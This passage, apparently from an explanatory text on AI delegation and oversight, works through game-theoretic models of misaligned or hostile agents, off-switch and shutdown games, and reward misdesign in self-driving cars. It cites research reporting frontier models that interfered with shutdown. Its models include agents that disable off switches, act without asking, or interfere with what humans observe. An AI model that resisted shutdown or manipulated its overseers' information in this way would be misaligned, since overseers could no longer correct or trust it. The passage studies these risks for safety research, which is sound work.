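The main theorem extends this to any number of groups. As α rises, the hospital switches the balanced groups to the smaller attribute one at a time, starting with those furthest from an even split. Once α passes one half, it stops revealing attributes for every group. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, 65% of one group and 52% of another need an ablation, so without the AI the hospital would treat everyone in both. By their formula, the hospital switches the 65% group when α reaches 12.5%, and the AI can then change the decision for at most 30% of those patients. It switches the 52% group when α reaches about 48%, and the AI can then change the decision for at most 4% of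 that group.

The worst case assumes both that the AI is misaligned and that the hospital is unlucky about which patients need treatment. In a group where 25% of patients need treatment, a misaligned AI can get the hospital to treat only the small part that the attribute singles out. This does harm only if most patients in that part don't need treatment. If they all do, the worst the AI can do is leave everyone untreated, which would have happened without it anyway. The AI's aims don't affect which patients are ill, so a hospital that used the probability of misalignment as α, a reading Fudenberg and Liang offer, would be too cautious in such a group.

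The June 2026 revision of *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) changed the model so that the designer fixes how many patients in each group get treatment and the AI chooses which ones. If 40% of patients need treatment and the quota is 40%, a misaligned AI can no longer get 60% treated, so the worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4 and the intermediate option disappears.

The designer can also limit how informative the AI's inputs are, and the best limits are one-sided. Suppose treatment would help 4/9 of patients and the worst case has a weight of 5/8. With unrestricted inputs, the designer should not use the AI. Now suppose the designer can find inputs that may identify patients who are certain to benefit, but can never single out a group in which fewer than a third would benefit. With a quota of one patient in six, the payoff is 1/6 in the best case and −1/18 in the worst, for a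 weighted payoff of 1/36. Such inputs are hard to find because the designer has to know that no subgroup does very badly without knowing how the inputs relate to the outcome.

### Delegating one decision or every decision

The hospital delegates one kind of decision, and the delegation model covers one choice of action. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when a designer should let an agent make every decision. If the designer and agent have the same values, this requires total trust. Total trust means that whenever the designer learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least t, the designer also expects it to be at least t.

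For agents with different values, their theorem requires near-perfect alignment. It has five premises:

- Designer and agent both maximise expected utility.
- The agent is certain of its own beliefs and values.
- If the agent is indifferent between two options, the designer thinks it might choose either.
- The designer prefers some outcome to another, and there are acts that guarantee each of them.
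- Acts can be combined freely, so for any two acts and any event there is a third that matches one act if the event happens and the other if it doesn't.

Under these premises, a designer is willing to delegate every decision only if the agent shares every strict preference between acts that the designer would have after learning the agent's beliefs and values. This must hold for each set of beliefs and values the agent might have.

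The proof uses the freedom to combine acts. Suppose that, for some beliefs and values, the agent would choose b where the designer would want a. We can then construct a decision between two options that are a and b if the agent has those beliefs and values, and identical to each other otherwise. The designer does worse by delegating this decision, and so is not willing to delegate every decision.

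At the pedestrian crossing, a car that brakes when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1.1%, instead of 1%, fails the requirement because some sensor could produce a posterior of 1.05%, and the car would drive on when the designer wanted it to brake. But the only posteriors at that crossing are 0.13%, 2.9% and 32%, so the car does exactly what the designer wants. Even at 1.05%, the mistake would add only about 0.05 to the expected loss. The theorem counts every disagreement, however small or rare, so it is a reason against unlimited delegation but gives little indication of how much would be lost by using an imperfect agent in practice.

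Herrmann and colleagues illustrate limited delegation with a bet on rain. The designer thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will say 60% or 40%, and the designer believes it is so underconfident that rain is certain if the agent says 60% and impossible if the agent says 40%. Whatever the price of the bet, the designer does at least as well by letting the agent decide as by deciding without its forecast. But a designer who had heard the forecast would disagree with the agent about some bets. If the bet cost $0.90 and paid $1 for rain, an agent that thought rain 60% likely would refuse it, and the designer would accept.

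When a designer doesn't know which decisions will come up, Herrmann and colleagues compare the expected results with and without the agent. An agent may also have greater *reach*, meaning access to options the designer would never have. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can open any of three boxes, while Bob can open the same three and two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, the average payoff is about 0.67 for Alice and 1.9 for Bob. Alice would gain from delegating even if Bob kept 1 for himself each time. Greater reach can also make delegation worse, since an agent with more options can do more damage.

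The delegation model leads to a similar conclusion. An agent with a bias of 0.2 is far from perfectly aligned, but with full freedom it still causes less than half the loss of a fixed action. A designer who fears larger disagreements on a wider range of tasks can permit only the tasks where full freedom would cause less loss than a fixed action.

### What counts as the worst case

These models lead to different advice partly because they guard against different risks. The standard delegation model and Example II use averages throughout. Jia assumes that the designer knows the bias and the average of the state, but not its distribution, and guards against the worst distribution with that average. The best rule is then to draw a cap at random and tell it to the agent, because any single cap does badly under some distribution. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) assumes no knowledge of the distribution.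 The best rule can then allow a default action and a random range of higher actions, and forbid the actions between the default and that range.

*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) models the agent as an adviser that reports its belief truthfully with a known probability and otherwise says whatever does the most harm. The designer's best response is to take moderate reports at face value and treat extreme ones as less extreme. If there are only two possible states of the world, the designer should ignore an adviser that is truthful less than half the time. With more states, advice can be worth using even when the probability that it is truthful is much lower.

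| Model | What the designer knows | What the designer guards against | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard delegation | The bias and the distribution of states | Nothing beyond the average loss | A cap of 1 − b |
| Example II | The distributions of biases and states | Nothing beyond the average loss | One cap for all agents |
| Jia | The bias and the average state | The worst distribution of states | A random cap |
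| *Friend or Foe* (2025) | The share of each group who need treatment | A hostile AI and the most harmful link between attribute and need | Attributes that single out limited groups, or none |
| Dworczak and Smolin | The probability that the adviser is truthful, and how accurate it is | The most harmful false reports | Moderate extreme advice |
| Herrmann and colleagues, every decision | The probabilities of different beliefs and values in the agent | Any decision on which delegation does worse | Delegate only with near-perfect alignment |

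Dworczak and Smolin show that when a designer must choose between two actions and has no other information, the best rule is usually either to follow the advice fully or to ignore it. At the crossing, following a truthful adviser gives a loss of 0.295 per approach, and always braking gives a loss of 0.98. A hostile adviser with the same sensor would recommend braking when the reading is low and driving on otherwise, and following that advice gives a loss of about 2.67. The designer should therefore follow the advice only if the adviser is more than about 71% likely to be truthful.

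The standard cap protects much less against hostility than against bias. Suppose the designer permits actions from 0 to 0.8, which is right for an agent with a bias of 0.2. An agent with a much larger upward bias would always choose 0.8, for a loss of about 0.17. A hostile agent would choose whichever end of the range was further from the state, for a loss of about 0.46. If there is more than a 12.5% chance that the agent is hostile, this range is worse than a fixed action, although a narrower range around 0.5 may still be better. Designers who rely on a cap therefore need evidence that the agent's errors are mostly in one direction, and an estimate of their size.

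## When an agent with private information should accept shutdown

A cap restrains a biased agent even when nobody is watching it. A designer can also let a person stop the agent, but this helps only if the agent doesn't interfere with the off switch. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to interfere, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues observed some frontier models interfering with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown.

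### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would choose to leave its switch working. The agent is considering an action worth U to a human. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can wait. The human then either lets it act, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

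The agent wants the human to get the highest payoff but is unsure of U, the action's payoff to the human, which the human knows. Suppose the agent believes there is a 70% chance that U is +10 and a 30% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the agent waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and otherwise stops it, for a payoff of 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, which is 3 more than acting at once because the human prevents the harmful cases.

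In general, the gain from waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = min{E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)]}.

The first term is the gain over switching off, and the second is the gain over acting at once. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the agent thinks U could have either sign. So even an agent that is 99% sure its action is good does best to wait, though it gains less by doing so.

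The result depends on the human's judgement. If the human makes the wrong decision in a fraction e of cases, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, which is better than acting only when e is below 30%. For an agent that is 95% sure its action is good, the limit falls to 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

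Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact limit for a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. This human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is optimal exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With β = 1, an agent that expects U to be 1 waits if the standard deviation of its belief about U is 2, but acts alone if further evidence reduces that standard deviation to 1. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that when the human is boundedly rational, an agent without uncertainty will disable its switch.

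Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that deliberately keeping an agent more uncertain than its evidence justifies makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of available actions. They also assume that the agent can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent may not value learning at all, or may not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

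### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant, so the agent loses nothing by waiting. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) gave the human and the agent separate observations in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. The two players still have the same payoff, and they choose the pair of policies that maximises its average.

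In one example, an assistant can run a piece of code on a user's computer. Only the assistant sees whether the code is type A or B, and only the user sees whether the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. All six combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Version | Payoff from running type A | Payoff from running type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
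| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. The user knows only the version, and the average payoff from running the code is −2 on version 1.0, 0.5 on 1.1 and 3 on 2.0. The user therefore stops the code on 1.0 and allows it on the other two. The overall average payoff is (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6, or about 1.17.

These decisions suit type B but not type A. With type A, the user stops the code on version 1.0, where it would do some good, and allows it on version 1.1, where it does harm. Asking the user is then worth (0 − 2 + 3)/3, or 0.33, while running the code without asking is worth (1 − 2 + 3)/3, or 0.67. With type B, asking is worth 2 and running the code without asking is worth only 0.33. The best plan is to run type A without asking and ask about type B, which raises the overall average to 1.33.

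The user in this example is perfectly rational and wants what the assistant wants, so the user's mistakes come only from not knowing the code type. Garber and colleagues prove that if the human already knows whatever the agent observes, always waiting is one of the best plans, as in the original game. If the agent already knows whatever the human observes, never waiting is one of the best plans.

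### Why more information can mean less waiting

An assistant can defer less to a better-informed user, as the code example shows. Suppose the user sees only the first digit of the version. Running the code on a version that starts with 1 is worth −0.75 on average, so the user stops it on those versions and allows it only on 2.0. Waiting is then worth 1 for either type of code, more than running it without asking, so the assistant always waits. Showing the user the full version number raises the best average payoff from 1 to 1.33, and the assistant stops asking about type A.

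Giving the agent better information can have the reverse effect. In another example, a programming assistant sees how many bugs a program has, but only the programmer knows whether they are a novice or an expert. Fixing the bugs automatically can introduce new ones.

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

If the assistant can't tell "some" bugs from "many", it does best to ask when there are few and fix them without asking otherwise. If it can tell them apart, it also asks when there are "some", because an expert would rightly refuse. This raises the best average payoff from 1.67 to 1.83.

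Since these problems arise because neither side knows what the other has seen, letting the agent send a message should help. It does raise the payoff, but the agent may wait less. The next table adapts an example from Garber and colleagues. The agent sees X, Y or Z, the human sees a number from 1 to 4, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. (The last column differs slightly from theirs, because with their numbers a plan of always waiting does equally well when there are two messages.)

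| Human sees | Payoff from acting if the agent sees X | If it sees Y | If it sees Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the agent always waits and the human allows the action only on seeing 4. If the agent can send one of two messages while it waits, the best use of them is to tell the human whether it has seen X or Y. The human then allows the action on seeing 1 or 4 if the agent reports X, and on seeing 2 or 4 if it reports Y.

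The agent has no message left for Z. If it waited there and sent the message for Y, the human would allow the action on 2 and 4, for a total of −2 + 10 = 8. Acting without asking gives a total of −2 − 2 + 3 + 10 = 9. With a third message, the human would also know about Z and would allow the action on 3 and 4, for a total of 13.

| Messages the agent can choose from | Best average payoff | Best average payoff if the agent always waits | When the agent waits in the best plan |
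|---|---|---|---|
| One (so it conveys nothing) | 2.50 | 2.50 | Always |
| Two | 3.25 | 3.17 | On X and Y |
| Three | 3.58 | 3.58 | Always |

When the agent has two messages, Garber and colleagues can have it wait as rarely as they like by making Z much more common than X and Y and adjusting the payoffs.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns the best payoff and the other concerns how often the agent waits. New messages or observations leave every earlier plan available, since either side can ignore them, so the best payoff can't fall. But they also make new plans possible, and the best of these may involve more waiting or less. In the two-message case, even an agent that had to wait every time would do better than it did without messages, and only slightly worse than an agent free to act alone.

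The payoff guarantee requires both sides to coordinate on the best plan, and finding that plan is computationally hard (NP-complete). Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a human who decides from their own observation alone and infers nothing from the agent's waiting. In one example, giving this human more precise information lowers the average payoff from 0.50 to 0.33. The less informed human allows more actions, and the agent switches itself off when it sees that an action is likely to be bad. The better-informed human refuses some actions that would have done good, because they can't see what the agent sees. So an agent that shares this human's goals would have a reason to keep them less informed. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that even with a human who plays optimally, the best assistant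 must sometimes interfere with what the human observes.

### Building in deference despite the cost

In the code example, where the assistant and the user share the same goals, an assistant that always asks gives up 0.17 per case. This doesn't mean a designer should let a real agent override people, because the calculation depends on shared goals and the designer is unsure whether the agent has them. An assistant that runs code without asking may know something the user doesn't or want something the user doesn't, and the user sees the same behaviour in both cases.

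Even a small chance that the assistant has other goals can justify requiring permission. Suppose such an assistant would use its freedom to do damage of 20 that the user would otherwise have stopped. Requiring permission is then better once the chance of such an assistant exceeds 1 in 121, or about 0.8%. Garber and colleagues also caution that the payoff in their model may leave out some of what people care about, so the plan that maximises it is not always desirable.

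Designers could try to train deference directly. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which extends the off-switch game to many steps, the agent chooses between acting and asking, and its incentive to ask comes from learned rewards instead of uncertainty about what people want. But rewarding the wrong thing can lead an agent to block its shutdown or cause it, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists avoiding both as a requirement. A theorem by Elliott Thornley, discussed in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), shows how hard this is. Under its conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, and one that prefers to be off will try to press it. The theorem doesn't establish how much difference these attempts make, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines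 whether it supports catastrophic conclusions.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids this by rewarding the agent for waiting, whatever the human then decides. The agent has five goals in order of priority:

1. wait for the human's decision;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid irreversible effects;
5. do the task.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for acting without permission. Nayebi presents this as an answer to Garber and colleagues, because the agent waits for permission regardless of what either side observes.

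The objection is that such an agent doesn't use what it knows. In the code example, it would let the user stop type A on version 1.0, although running it would have been better. The loss is larger in the programming example, where an assistant that always asks averages 1.50 instead of 1.83. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking carries no penalty, but in practice people have limited time to answer.

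However, an agent that always waits can still share its information. If the assistant can tell the user the code type, the user makes the right decision in all six cases and the average payoff is 1.67, more than the 1.33 from letting the assistant act alone. Waiting lowers the payoff only to the extent that the agent can't communicate its information. The loss would be small for a code type, but large for the drone whose operator can't interpret its laser measurements.

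Waiting also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a careless human may approve harmful actions. Nayebi proves that people are no worse off on average if the human switches the agent off whenever acting looks worse than shutdown, given what the human knows, and if shutdown is not itself harmful on average. The second condition would fail for a system that keeps a patient's ventilator running.

Nayebi's guarantees for a trained agent are weaker than they look. They assume that the learned goals are close to the intended ones in every possible history, including those that never occurred in training. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as an ordinary machine-learning one of data coverage and generalisation, but Friedl and colleagues showed that good behaviour in training doesn't determine which goal an agent has learned. The guarantee of benefit over many steps also requires the agent's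 expected usefulness in its worst safe situation to be at least the maximum possible in any situation. This can hold only when the two are equal, in which case the theorem allows no error.

Agents that each defer when alone may stop deferring when they act together. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can happen when the agents' actions interact, but not when the value of two agents' actions together is the sum of their separate values. A designer who has only tested each agent separately would miss this.

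The case for building in deference seems strong when people can understand the agent's reports and shutdown is safe. Where asking is too slow or wasteful, the designer can grant specific exceptions in advance. In the code example, the designer could allow the assistant to run type A without asking and require permission for type B, which gives the full 1.33. Engineers could then check the logs to confirm that everything the assistant ran without asking was type A.

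## Self-driving cars

*When Engineering Meets Economics*, by Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, divides a driverless car's software into three stages. Perception turns camera, radar and laser measurements into objects such as pedestrians and lanes, planning chooses a path, and control sets the steering and brakes. Developers can write rules or train a network for each stage. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, has published rules that pair a condition the car can check immediately with a response, such as braking when the car in front is too close. One rule calls for caution where the view is limited, but it doesn't specify how cautious the car should be when there is a 2.9% chance of a pedestrian.

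The developer also decides where the car may drive. By November 2026, Waymo operated in 15 US cities. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the company enters new places by running closed-course trials and then phased tests on public roads.

During a drive, people see little of the car's sensor data in time to affect what it does. Waymo has said that its cars can send a question to a remote worker, who looks at the camera feeds and answers while the car stays in control. That may help with a blocked street, but nobody can answer in the fraction of a second a car may have to react at a crossing.

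Waymo sees far more after a drive than during it. It owns all the cars covered by its school-bus recall, according to its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), so it can change the policy of a whole fleet at once. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo changed its operations the same day, according to its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), but that car had already reached the water under the old policy. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA (2026) described the defect as software that might let the vehicles slow down and then drive into standing water.

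### Copying a driver who sees more

Much of a self-driving car's training can be imitation. A network learns from recordings to predict an expert driver's next action. The expert may be a person or, in a simulator, a program. This method can cause problems when the expert sees something that the network can't.

An expert at the crossing who can see around the van brakes when a pedestrian is there and otherwise drives on, for a loss of zero. The learner gets only the sensor's reading and the expert's action. A pedestrian is present for 32% of high readings, so the expert drives on in 68% of the recordings with a high reading, and in 97% of those with a medium one. A learner that copies the expert's most frequent action for each reading never brakes. One that matches the expert's frequencies brakes after 32% of high readings, but at random, regardless of whether a pedestrian is there.

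| What the learner does | Pedestrians it does not stop for, per 10,000 approaches | Needless stops, per 10,000 approaches | Expected cost per approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert's most frequent action | 200 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Copies the expert's frequencies | 153 | 153 | 1.53 |
| Makes the best use of the reading | 10 | 1,960 | 0.295 |

Both copies have a higher loss than a car that has no sensor and always brakes, whose loss is 0.98. Extra recordings wouldn't help, because the learner already has the right frequencies. The designer can give the learner a better sensor or restrict the expert to the learner's view. An expert who saw only the sensor reading would brake on medium and high readings, and the learner could copy that exactly. The expert's loss would rise from 0 to 0.295, and the learner's would fall to the same figure.

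In this example, the designer can fix the problem more easily by comparing the expert's braking frequency after each reading with the 1% cut-off. The expert brakes exactly when someone is in the road, so that frequency is the probability of a pedestrian. This stops working if the expert also brakes for cats and potholes, because the frequency then combines dangers that call for different cut-offs.

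The human demonstrator can also see less than the car. The car's laser sensor works in the dark, where a human driver may fail to notice a shape behind a van and drive on. A network trained to copy such drivers learns to drive on too, even when its own sensor data justify stopping.

### From copying people to copying a cheat

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces driving by imitation back to ALVINN, an early network that turned images of the road into steering commands. PilotNet, trained on human driving, later controlled a car on real roads. The same image can require a left or right turn depending on the destination, so researchers began to give the network a navigation command along with the image.

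A harder problem was that small errors compound. If a network that copies human drivers drifts towards the kerb, it reaches positions that no human driver put the car in, where its next error tends to be larger. To address this, Waymo researchers trained ChauffeurNet on 30 million examples of expert driving and altered some of the data to produce situations such as collisions and driving off the road. Di and colleagues report that the Waymo researchers also ran the network on a real car.

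In 2019 Dian Chen and colleagues introduced Learning by Cheating, a method that splits the task into two stages. In a simulator, they first trained a teacher that had the exact layout of the road and the position of everyone on it. They then trained a student, which had only camera images, to copy the teacher. The teacher makes no perception errors, and researchers don't need to pay people to drive in the simulator. But the teacher can also act on things the student's cameras can't see, such as what is behind a van.

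In the same year, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine showed that giving the *learner* more information can make it perform worse, a problem they called *causal confusion*. In their example, the camera also films the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose each stop lasts three seconds and the camera takes ten images a second. The light is already on in 29 of the 30 images, so the rule "brake if the light is on" predicts the driver's actions almost perfectly. It fails on the first image, when the driver reacts to a pedestrian. A car that learned this rule would never begin to brake, because its light comes on only once it is braking.

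On the recordings, this rule scores almost as well as the right one, as with the competing rules behind goal misgeneralisation. De Haan and colleagues proposed telling such rules apart by letting the learner act or by asking the expert about selected situations. Either method breaks the link in the recordings between the light and the pedestrian.

### Handicapping the expert

By 2025 the students had stopped improving at a level well below their teachers. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) argued in *LEAD* that part of the problem came from the teachers, which researchers had built to drive well and then not modified. They searched an existing rule-based expert for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, for places where it used information that its student lacked.

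| Mismatch | Before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The expert reacts to road users whom the student's cameras can't see | The expert ignores people, vehicles and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, with allowance for weather and darkness |
| Uncertainty | The expert knows every vehicle's exact speed and acceleration, so it leaves small safety margins | The expert also brakes for visible hazards nearby, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across their path |
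| Intent | The expert follows a detailed route, while the student gets a single target point | The student gets the previous, current and next target points, and its network combines them with the sensor data at an earlier stage |

The visibility change alone would not be enough, because an expert that ignores hidden pedestrians drives past a parked van as if nobody could be behind it, and its student learns to do the same. At the crossing, the right response to a medium reading is to brake, even though there is probably nobody there. The uncertainty changes add some of that caution through hand-written rules of thumb.

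Nguyen and colleagues tested the students on two main benchmarks in the simulator. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 km, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres. The driving score is the percentage of the route the car completes, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction.

| Driver | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Student of the old expert | 23 | 84 |
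| Same network, student of the new expert | 34 | 85 |
| With the target point combined earlier | 41 | 87 |
| With three target points | 42 | 89 |
| With more data, more sensors and a larger network | 62 | 95 |
| The new expert | 73 | 97 |

The second row is the cleanest evidence because only the teacher changed. The student gained 11 points on the long routes and about 1 on the short ones, where the old student had less room to improve. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of visibility and uncertainty, because Nguyen and colleagues changed both at once. Their handicapped expert drove about as well as the old one. Both scored 73 on the long routes, though average route completion fell from 100% to 93%. So the simulator's expert gave up much less performance than the expert at the crossing would.

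Weakening the student's reliance on its target point made it leave its route more often, although it had fewer infractions overall. The old student steered back towards the point whenever it strayed, which hid some of its errors.

The remaining gap is large in unfamiliar places. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the students on routes averaging 12 km in a town absent from their training data. The new student scored 3.5, compared with 1.1 for its predecessor and 36 for the old expert. On a version of the score adjusted for distance, the new student scored 4.0, which rose to 14.7 when its training included that town.

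They also report gains on recordings of real driving, including a rise from 28.3 to 31.4 on the NAVSIM v2 benchmark. But for those tests they used only the object labels from the simulated data, not the expert's driving, so the results don't show that a handicapped expert is a better teacher for real cars.

It is not yet known whether the method works with human demonstrators. A developer can't tell a driver to ignore a passer-by who waves. The developer could delete the recordings in which drivers reacted to something the sensors missed, but that would remove many examples of stopping and make the copy more likely to keep driving.

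### Reward functions that prefer a crash

Training with a reward can teach a car to do things its demonstrators never did. Waymo researchers reported in 2023 that they had combined imitation with a simple penalty for unsafe driving, using more than 100,000 miles of urban driving data. Di and colleagues cite a reduction in failures of more than 38% on the most challenging scenarios. But someone has to decide how large the penalty for a crash should be.

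Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined how researchers had chosen reward functions in 19 publications. In one check, they compared leaving a car parked, which is obviously better, with driving halfway to the destination and crashing. They could work out the result for nine of the reward functions, and seven scored the crash higher.

Their next check finds how much risk a reward function accepts. It looks for the probability p of arriving safely at which a trip is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

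value of staying parked = p × value of arriving + (1 − p) × value of crashing halfway.

Suppose a car earns 1 for every kilometre and loses C in a crash. If it crashes once every C kilometres, it scores the same as a parked car. A designer who sets the penalty at 20 has therefore approved, perhaps without noticing, any car that averages more than 20 km between crashes. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American and still score as well as a parked car. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where crashes hurt nobody.

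A realistic crash penalty could teach a beginner never to move, because at first it crashes all the time. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true level as the car improves. The lenient reward is then only a temporary training aid, and the final reward reflects what people want.

Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded habits, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, as well as results. A penalty for changing lanes usually encourages smooth driving, but it also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This catches bad behaviour in the situations the team tries, but Knox and colleagues warn that it may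 fit the reward to those situations, with unknown effects elsewhere.

Later work has simplified the rewards. CaRL, which Bernhard Jaeger and colleagues published in 2025, gives the car one main reward, for completing its route, and infractions reduce that reward or end the drive. Guan and colleagues consider reinforcement learning most useful alongside imitation, for example to teach a car to recover from its own errors. In Waymo's benchmark for rare and dangerous scenes, people rate possible paths, and a car scores well if its planned path is close to one they rated highly. This has the evaluator's problem again, because the raters judge what they can make out in the recording.

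The crash test, which checks whether a score ranks crashing below staying parked, is still worth running. CARLA's driving score, which Nguyen and colleagues used to compare their students, fails it. A parked car completes none of its route and scores 0, while a car that crashes halfway scores 50 multiplied by a factor above zero. This does little harm when the score only ranks cars that all drive, but training directly on it would reward a car more for crashing halfway than for staying parked.

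### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo's recalls are mostly software updates or limits on where its cars may drive. Five of them, reported within a year, concern how the cars respond to something on the road.

| Reported | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Cars moved off before a stopped school bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm | Software update |
| May 2026 | Cars might slow down and then drive into standing water | Changes to operations |
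| June 2026 | Cars might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed | Software update from 16 June |
| November 2026 | Cars might enter a closed freeway lane and keep going | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a fix |
| November 2026 | Cars might not stay stopped when an officer directs traffic | Software update, completed on 6 November |

Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* reports that Waymo's Field Safety Committee met on 20 April to discuss a construction-zone event from 11 April and five others. A car could enter a closed zone because it fails to recognise the closure, and so lacks the information it needs, or because it recognises the closure but chooses badly. Either fault could come from the training data, a reward, a hand-written rule or a map, and the incidents alone aren't enough to tell which.

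According to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), Waymo began to install an update on 16 June that was meant to detect and avoid these zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which draws on the later recall documents, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. That day, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

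California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* adds that the department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May, and that the ban will stay until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, but it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

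The DMV's order works like the caps that suit a biased agent. The regulator can't inspect or repair the cars' driving policy, so it bars the cars from driving where the policy has failed and still allows them on city streets, where it trusts them more.

The recall over officers' signals followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. An officer who has told a car to stop is still there when a passing lorry hides them. To keep obeying the officer, the car has to carry its belief from one moment to the next, as with the two successive readings at the crossing.

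In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had failed to prevent violations involving school buses, because most of the reported violations came after the company said it had deployed the update. A correction is itself a new policy, so a developer has to show that it works in situations the engineers did not have in mind when they wrote it.

Waymo said in September 2026 that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That works out to about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the distance as 271 million driverless miles and notes that the difference was larger for pedestrians and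 cyclists.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The study covered about 50 million miles and a different set of crashes, so its 68% reduction neither confirms nor contradicts the figure of 82%. But the result makes it hard to believe that the advantage comes only from how the company counts crashes.

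The good record and the freeway ban are compatible. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents injured anyone, so they don't appear in the injury figures. Even if one in 100 such incursions led to an injury, 11 of them would add only about 0.1 to a total of 185. A crash rate averaged over 271 million miles mostly reflects common situations, so it could stay excellent even if the cars handled a rare situation badly. To judge whether Waymo is worse than human drivers at this, one would also need to know how often they enter closed lanes.

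### What it pays a developer to train for

Regulators, courts and customers have much the same problem with a developer as the developer has with its car. The company has the logs, the test results and the cut-offs, and outsiders have to influence its choices through rules they set in advance. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Passengers notice every needless stop but rarely learn that the car overlooked someone, who is usually not a customer.

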